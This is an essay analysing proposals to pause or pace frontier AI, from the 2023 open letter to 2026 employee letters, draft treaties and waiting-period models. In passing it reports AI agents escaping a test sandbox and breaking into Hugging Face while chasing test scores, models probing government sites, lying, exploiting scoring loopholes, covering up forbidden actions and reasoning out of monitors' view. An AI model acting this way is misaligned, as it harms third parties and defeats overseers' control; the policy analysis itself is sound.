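# Whether frontier AI development should be paused, and how long a pause would need to last

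## What a pause is and how the proposals have changed since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, including models that their developers have not released. A few companies build them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in the United States. A pause means that developers stop increasing the capability of frontier AI, though people may keep using existing models. Pacing means slowing that growth instead of stopping it. Since March 2023, scientists, campaigners and, most recently, the companies' own employees have proposed one or the other, mainly because they worry that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning to control them.

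A developer makes a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The developer then tests the model, often uses it internally for code and research, and may eventually release it to customers. A pause can apply to any of these stages, which is one reason two people who both favour "a pause" may want different things.

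### What stops, who stops, and what ends it

Most proposals target training, but governments can also hold back releases, as the US government has done. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of service for several weeks in mid-2026, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Such a hold keeps a model from customers but lets its developer train the next one. Developers can also pause internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve its successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

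If a pause stops training but not chip design, computing power keeps getting cheaper, and developers can use all of that gain on the day the pause ends. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reproduces a calculation by Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses, which assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. The concern therefore applies far more to long pauses than to short ones, since six months would add only about 15%. PauseAI doubts that such a jump is likely but still wants the pause to cover relevant hardware improvements.

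A pause could cover one firm, one country or the whole world. A single firm can stop immediately, but its rivals would carry on. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each firm does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even though everyone might be safer if all slowed down together. Countries face the same problem. PauseAI warns that a national pause could leave the most dangerous step to a less cooperative state, so it wants a treaty.

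A pause can end on a set date, end when someone judges that a condition has been met, or be left open-ended. A set date fixes the length in advance but doesn't guarantee how much safer the world will be by then. A condition can specify how much safer the world must be before the pause ends, but the length can then only be forecast, and much depends on who judges whether the condition has been met.

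### From six months to no stated length

The best-known early proposal is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter has 31,810 signatures, but no general pause followed.

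The six-month length does not seem to have been based on an estimate of how long the work would take. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the regulation and oversight it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It defended the pause by arguing that it could channel political will and that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It also stressed that the request was narrow, since most AI research and the use of systems already on the market would continue.

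PauseAI rejects the fixed term. Its pause has an "indeterminate length" and ends when there is broad technical and democratic consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. Elsewhere on the same page, however, it says that development should resume when building "provably safe AI" becomes possible. That is a much harder test, since experts can agree that an engineering method is safe long before anyone proves it. The pause might last some years under the first test but might never end under the second. PauseAI warns that a permanent taboo would forfeit the benefits of AI, and it proposes to avoid one by clearly stating the conditions for resuming. It would also allow certain training runs during the pause if developers can assure their safety.

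PauseAI's proposed limits are out of date. The group would stop new general models that have more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, or are likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Models on sale in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, so a ban at that level would now prevent companies from building new systems weaker than ones their customers already use. Any proposal that names a model as its ceiling has this problem after a year or two.

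The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* names no specific model. In one sentence, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The statement launched on October 22, 2025, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By a later count from the Future of Life Institute, 134,015 people had signed.

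The statement asks for less than the 2023 letter in that companies could keep training better models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence, but it asks for much more in that the prohibition has no end date. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, nevertheless said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. PauseAI, which proposes its own capability limit, admits that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A prohibition on superintelligence would therefore need some earlier threshold for stopping development, which the statement does not specify.

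There is some evidence of public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, cites a US poll in which 64% said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that answer doesn't show this, because a person may want regulation and still want their country to get there first.

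### What changed in 2026

Until 2026 the pressure for a pause came mostly from outside the leading companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* traces the change to three disclosures. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company said that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and it became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own AI agents, which are models that carry out long computer tasks on their own.

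The target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, in a closed environment. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to get into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with the test. Nolan also reports that Redwood Research, one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in, concluded that the models were pursuing higher test scores and not a longer-term scheme. That is somewhat reassuring, but the harm came from an internal test, so a rule that only delayed releases would not have prevented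 it.

A week later, on July 28, employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,224 a day later, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun human understanding and control, and that no company or country can easily slow down alone. They ask the US government to back an international effort on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, as quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*.

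So the letter doesn't call for a stop, set a length or state a condition. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes it as a request for the ability to brake, and notes that the signatories disagree. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that many of those he had spoken to "don't want a pause", but Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that survival depends on slowing the race. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, which thezvi reproduces, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The 2023 signatories wanted to stop first and build oversight during the pause, whereas the employees want to build the means to slow development first and decide later whether to use it.

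In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also told the labs that coordinated pacing is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. President Trump said the same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The halts that firms have already made

Companies have meanwhile paused parts of their own work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Anthropic had its own incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company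 stopped the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of that training was running again by the start of September, though some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that it did so hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident" in additional safeguards, and said it expected to pause again in future. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that used a configuration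 error to get limited internet access, and dates the restart to October 1, about a week after OpenAI announced the pause. The pause was conditional, but OpenAI, which wanted to resume, also decided whether the condition had been met. The day before OpenAI described the restart publicly, on October 23, two outside evaluators reported weaknesses they had found in its internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

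Amodei disclosed on November 30 that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to run it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. This latest delay did not follow an incident, and he would wait longer if necessary. Lotz quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" among US companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, and a halt to AI progress "infeasible and undesirable".

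These episodes show that a frontier company can stop some training for weeks and survive commercially. They are weak evidence about a pause across the whole field, because each company chose when to stop, what to stop and when to resume. Anthropic also distinguishes the two cases, saying that a company can decide its own pace but that pacing the whole industry requires coordination with government that others can verify.

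### Hazard and readiness

Whether a longer pause is safer depends on the kind of danger it addresses. A hazard is the chance per month or year that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. If one in twenty boilers still working after ten years breaks down within the next year, a working ten-year-old boiler has a hazard of 5% a year.

A state hazard is a danger that builds up with time spent at a given level of technology. For example, a house on a flood plain with a 1% chance of flooding each year has an almost 10% chance of flooding within ten years, and about a 26% chance within thirty. The risk from criminal use of AI models already on the market also builds up over time, and a pause on training does not end that use.

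A step hazard comes from moving to a more capable level, however fast the move is made. General anaesthesia carries this kind of risk for a patient with a weak heart, and delaying the operation by a month makes it safer only if doctors use the month to treat the heart. The Hugging Face break-in looks mostly like a step hazard, since it came from testing models with a new level of hacking ability in an environment that could not contain them. A pause postpones such steps but makes them safer only if somebody uses the time well, and state hazards keep adding up meanwhile.

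During a pause, society has to improve its readiness, meaning its ability to handle advanced AI. Readiness has four parts: safety knowledge, institutions, coordination, and the quality of collective judgement. The 2023 letter included requests relevant to all four. For knowledge, it asked for safety research and protocols; for institutions, regulators, auditors and liability rules; for coordination, a verifiable agreement among all the main developers; and for collective judgement, tools that help people tell real from synthetic media. The four parts may improve at different speeds. OpenAI found and fixed holes in its containment within days in September 2026, while the Future of Life Institute never expected regulators and auditors to be in place within the six-month pause it proposed.

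## The case for a long pause that ends when conditions are met

Advocates of the longest pause do not set an end date. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence reliably safe, that the first failure might be irreversible, and that the missing knowledge is years away. They conclude that developers should stop until somebody has that knowledge. Their argument focuses mostly on the danger, but the length of the pause depends on how long it takes to gain the knowledge, which is the part they know least about.

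Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold the strictest version of this position. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban of unlimited duration. Because they think the safety problem is too hard for today's scientists and that nobody can trust an AI to solve it, they suggest that people with enhanced intelligence could do the research. That could mean a very long wait. If enhancement worked only on embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need 20 years or more to grow up and train. PauseAI also mentions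 human enhancement, but only as a fallback if ordinary safety research stalls.

Scher and his co-authors, who also work at MIRI, need only a weaker claim, because they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These probabilities are guesses, since no superintelligence has ever existed. But a reader can accept the argument without expecting extinction, as long as they doubt that anyone can rule it out.

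The doubt comes from how developers make these systems. They train a model by adjusting up to trillions of parameters, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Engineers can't find a goal in those parameters or set one by hand. They can only test how the model behaves and hope it behaves the same way in situations they did not test.

Scher and colleagues accept that humanity would probably survive most AI disasters, including large cyberattacks and mass unemployment. People could then learn from those disasters, but not from a system that had permanently taken control. The draft treaty in the same paper defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which makes the first failure irreversible more or less by definition. It seems plausible to me that AI that beats the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks would have that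 power, but nobody has shown that it would.

The claim that the knowledge is years away is a judgement about the state of the field. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so governments should prepare for decades. This is really an argument against fixing the length. If the knowledge arrived in two years, a conditional pause could end in two years. (The computer engineer Wei Dai goes further and argues that long pauses gain value with length.)

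### How well alignment training works

In 2025 Scher and colleagues pointed to problems that developers had tried and failed to fix. Users could still phrase requests to get answers that developers meant to block. Models lied to users and exploited loopholes in the way developers scored them. Scher and colleagues argued that companies that can't solve these problems are unlikely to solve the harder ones that superintelligence will bring.

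Newer evidence comes from Jack Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a note published on December 3, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026). He reports that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That is a serious weakness in any plan to train a superintelligence to behave well, because the system would meet situations that no training had covered.

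Checking models is getting harder too. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers can instead look at a model's internal activity, which Lindsey's team now does. The team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work, but over the past year it moved towards research that should help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. I read this as a point in favour of a pause, because the people best placed to produce the missing knowledge are spending more of their time on the latest models'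 misbehaviour.

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Before the break-ins of 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most then-current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), though he remained very worried about future ones.

The best evidence that the work could go faster comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten known failures to reduce, one at a time, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each automated researcher searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a smaller model for about half an hour, and used the test scores to improve it. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test that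 the automated researchers had not trained against, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each on the same tests, and their methods did worse.

Eight hours is not long for a research problem, so the comparison somewhat favors the machines. The larger limitation is that all ten failures already had public tests. Chen and colleagues chose them for that reason and contrast them with problems where a human has to judge the answer and may be wrong. Anthropic concedes in its summary of the work, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", even though some failures are easy to count.

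MIRI researchers had expected companies to propose automating alignment research, and they replied that early automated researchers may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. The results from Chen and colleagues weaken this argument where an objective test can check the work, but not for superintelligence, for which no such test exists. There is good evidence that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. There is much less evidence about how many years it will take to learn how, and automated research could shorten the wait considerably if people find ways to check it.

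### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues also drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of governments that banned any training run using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit for further training of existing models would be 10^23. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of PauseAI's, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, exceeded it with about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

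Inspectors would begin with the chips. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so a cheat who stayed just under the limit would need two years to complete a forbidden run. At half speed, the efficiency used in the proposal's estimates of training costs, the run would take four years.

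Governments would also ban research that makes general AI more capable, which is probably the most controversial part of the plan. The paper describes the ban as undesirable but necessary for a long halt. Better algorithms have been cutting the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run just under the 10^22 limit could match what a 10^24 run achieves today, and nobody would be monitoring it. So a cap on training could hold for a few years without a research ban, but not for decades. To enforce the ban, governments would rely on intelligence work, interviews and protected whistleblowers. The paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

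The inspection rules have a gap that would apparently let the United States or China block an inspection of its own sites. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for an inspection, but the treaty's Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus, and its initial members are those two countries. They would have to rely on their own intelligence services to catch each other, and on sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware to stop a violator.

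The draft may also be out of date. It was designed for a halt that would begin before AI could do much of the work of AI research. It came with a warning that, after that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Although coding is only part of research, a treaty signed now would probably need those more invasive controls on use, and the 2025 text concentrates on training.

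The authors admit that a pause would have other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, secrets could leak during inspections, and a government could abuse its new surveillance powers. The authors judge these drawbacks smaller than the risk of continuing the AI race.

### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants many years, but would use most of them differently. Its clearest statement is *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), published the day after Amodei's November 30 essay. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up their work. America's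 lead over China is far too short to allow a slowdown that long, so he concludes that it would probably require a deal with China.

Measures by a single company do little to close the gap. Using its model, the group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

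The group would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, modeled on either its own Plan A or the MIRI treaty, which it calls Plan S. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down as well.

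This pause could end either because people had learnt enough or because diplomacy had failed. The second worries me more, because talks can drag on for years without clearly failing, and the American lead would shrink in the meantime. A president who wanted to resume could also declare failure early. But the US would give up some of its lead by stopping first, and China may find that more convincing than a promise to stop later.

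In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its preferred deal as a long scenario, *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the launch post by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026). Companies make all their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. The countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence, which implies that each side could destroy the other's AI hardware if the other cheated.

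The openness is meant to let governments see what everyone is doing and enforce limits on it. It is also meant to keep a handful of people from controlling the only superintelligences in the world. The AI Futures Project fears that would happen even if a company solved alignment.

For most of the scenario, companies keep making their models more capable, slowly and together, which is pacing rather than the temporary pause on frontier research that Semafor described. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, said the aim was to spread development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). The authors offer the deal as a recommendation, not a forecast, and they chose dates because a scenario needs them, so the ten-year delay should not be read as an estimate of how long alignment takes.

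The two plans rest on different views of how people learn to make AI safe. In Plan A, researchers can try their methods on each slightly stronger generation of models and see where they fail. MIRI researchers reply that nobody can predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability, so any of those steps could be fatal. PauseAI's proposal falls between the two because it would allow approved training runs. I think the hardest question in the case for a long pause is whether safety methods can be tested without stronger models. If they can't, a complete halt could last for decades without producing the knowledge needed to end it.

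### Could anyone tell that the conditions had been met?

The authors name several conditions for resuming. Some are much easier to check than others.

| Condition for resuming | Named by | What people could check | What would stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expert consensus that the methods work | PauseAI; Scher and colleagues | Surveys of researchers | Which experts count, how many must agree, and whether they are right |
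| Democratic consensus | PauseAI | Votes and opinion polls | Which countries' publics must agree |
| "Provably safe" AI | PauseAI | The steps of the proof | Whether its definition of "safe" fits the real world |
| A years-long record of solving alignment problems | Scher and colleagues | Published results and repeat experiments | Whether success on weaker models carries over to superintelligence |
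| Strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI | Scher and colleagues | Chip counts, inspections and staged break-ins | How strong is strong enough |
| A globally monitored development project | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors' reports | Whether the project is cautious enough |
| High confidence in how to build dangerous AI safely | Lifland | Forecasts by named experts | Whose confidence counts, and how high it must be |

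The conditions that inspectors could verify most easily, such as chip controls and a monitored project, are institutional. They could all be met even if nobody knew how to align a superintelligence.

A research record seems a more solid condition for ending a pause, and it could be made fairly rigorous. Researchers could predict in writing how a training method would affect the next, stronger model, and others could compare the prediction with what happened. Years of correct predictions would be good evidence of understanding. But under the MIRI treaty nobody could train the next, stronger model, so the record would cover only systems that existed when the halt began. Plan A would allow these tests but carry more risk along the way.

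Expert consensus can be measured only after someone has set a threshold for it. Suppose researchers repeated the 2023 survey and the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 38% to 8%. Some governments would call that consensus, while others would object that no engineer would open a bridge if 8% of the experts thought it had a one in ten chance of collapsing. Scher and colleagues leave the details of their conditions open, and governments would have to agree on thresholds in advance, before anyone knew whom a given threshold would favour.

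A vague standard can be useful when there are earlier cases to compare against. Courts can decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care, without measuring care, because they have seen thousands of operations, good and bad. A vague standard for superintelligence would have no earlier cases behind it.

It is therefore important that someone other than the developer judges whether the conditions have been met. OpenAI made that judgment itself when it ended its own pause. Under the MIRI treaty, lifting the restrictions would need the agreement of both the United States and China, so either could keep them in force. That rule guards against a hasty restart, but it also leads critics to fear a permanent ban. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large AI clusters and chip-making equipment. MIRI concedes that leaders who suspected a secret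 project might instead decide it was safer to abandon the treaty and build superintelligence themselves.

PauseAI also uses the exit condition to answer the worry that a pause would let less careful companies catch up with the leaders. It argues that this wouldn't matter, because nobody could resume until people knew how to build AI safely. This answer works only if the condition applies to every company and an outsider judges whether it has been met. If the condition is loose, the pause could end with more competitors at the frontier and no better idea of how to control what they build.

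### Stopping without knowing what comes next

Many people object that stopping AI development without a plan for afterwards is reckless. They ask how long the stop would last and what people would do with the time.

Regulators sometimes have to act before they can answer such questions. In March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed, aviation authorities grounded the aircraft around the world. They did not know how long the repairs would take, and American regulators cleared it to fly again only after 20 months. Waiting for a complete plan would have meant letting the aircraft carry passengers while regulators worked one out. AI development poses a similar problem if the next model could be dangerous, and a government that pauses it too early can at least lift the pause.

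The regulators who grounded the MAX already knew what a safe airliner looked like and had the authority to decide when the MAX met that standard, and airlines had other aircraft to fly. A pause on AI would start without an agreed standard or an established body to decide when it had been met. So the objection has some force against an indefinite pause, though less than its supporters think. Governments need to agree beforehand on who can end the pause and what evidence that body must see, and they need to pay for the research that would let it end. They can leave open what AI is for and what society should look like in 2050, since those decisions probably deserve more time and wider participation than a crisis allows.

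## A short wait, a well-timed pause, or a slower pace

Dario Amodei accepts much of the case for a pause, including that frontier AI is becoming dangerous faster than developers are learning to control it, but he wants companies to slow down rather than stop. Others who take a middle position would stop, but only briefly or only at a chosen moment. They hope to gain months, or a year or two. A pause that short would need far less agreement between governments than a treaty lasting decades, but they would have to time it well.

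### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing AI development (Amodei, 2026). First, he writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because models now help to build the next generation of models, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second reason is the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

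Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to work on alignment. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how people should use AI.

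This works only if lessons from today's models carry over to stronger ones. Lindsey's report that alignment training often generalises poorly makes that less certain, although an extra year might help to solve that sort of problem. The bacteria comparison could also apply again, since researchers in 2028 may see the models of 2026 as mice compared with their own.

The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The last two of these three arguments are reasons not to want a pause. The first also bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it assumes that authoritarian states would continue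 while American companies stopped. A pause that China joined and both sides could verify would address the first argument but not the other two.

Amodei differs from advocates of a long pause mainly in believing that companies can build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems in practice, but doubts that even the best current practice is anywhere near good enough for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, an extra year or two would mostly postpone the danger.

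### The waiting period

The second essay outlines five elements for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a numerical speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data, as they have for years. At the other, each model would build its successor without any human understanding the process. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far.

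He proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. He compares the waiting period to the control rods that keep a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

Such a rule needs a starting date that companies can't fudge. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that the developer send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each saved version of a model. Until the wait was over, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because some problems in stronger models take longer to show up. annawang would let developers keep training in the meantime, partly because a ban on further training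 would lead them to set aside fewer versions for testing.

The law would also have to define "significantly more capable". If it compared each model only with the one before, a company could advance in small steps and never trigger a wait. annawang would compare each model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small gains add up until they trigger a new wait. An auditor could release a single version early in an emergency, for example to stop a model that was already causing damage.

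Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter version of this rule. It waits 14 days before using a new model for research on making later models more capable, but can still use the model for safety research during that time. Amodei said the delay could get longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström first compared the September essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. After the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the lower speed from 50 to 85. Investors do not seem to have expected the wait to cost much. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on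 the news.

### Why a 60-day wait gains only four months

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how quickly AI improves once it does much of the research itself. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide the extra year or two he wants, whether or not that much time would be enough.

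The delay is short because, while the newest model is held back, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose a new model would let a company do research twice as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company does 60 days of work at the old speed. With the new model, it could have done that work in 30 days, so the wait delays its research by 30 days, not 60. If the new model were only 20% faster, the same wait would delay research by ten days.

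The company loses this time again with every generation, so the total delay can exceed 60 days. If research stopped completely during each 60-day wait, the delay would be far longer, adding up to almost a year over the six generations Häggström assumes.

Lifland reports similar figures from the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. Since both sets of estimates come from the same model, their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Lifland also assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. A law that started later or covered fewer models would cause shorter delays.

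A longer wait might close the gap. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting added about 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule, so the effect of each day seems to shrink as the wait gets longer. Even at 2.1, a one-year delay would need a wait of almost six months. The agency in Amodei's outline could in principle require that, but it is a much larger demand than a wait of 14 or even 60 days.

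### Four ways to slow one country's companies

Pacing appeals to people who think a pause would be a mistake. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI progress only to resume it later from a worse position. He likes the idea of choosing a speed that institutions can handle, but complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 about a week after the employees' open letter, sets out four options for regulating American companies without waiting for China. The options differ most in when they slow development. A month gained while models are still fairly weak is probably worth less than a month gained when they can do most of the research, because later models are more dangerous and more helpful with safety work.

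In a **full stop**, the government would forbid any improvement in frontier models, including unreleased ones. It could require companies to use their computing power only to serve outside customers and to leave any surplus idle. Companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new. They might still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. A stop gives extra time only at the level of capability models have reached when it begins. The group treats it as a stopgap until better rules are ready, and says it might be best to skip it if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away.

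**Floors on computing power.** Companies would have to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The group assumes that the published safety research would advance capability as much as another 5% of computing power would, so the effective share would be about 10%.

Companies would have to publish the research they did with their safety share because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much research is both. A company that used the share for capability research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors. But companies might keep their best algorithms out of experiments they had to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to frontier models. The group would therefore start with a minimum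 safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

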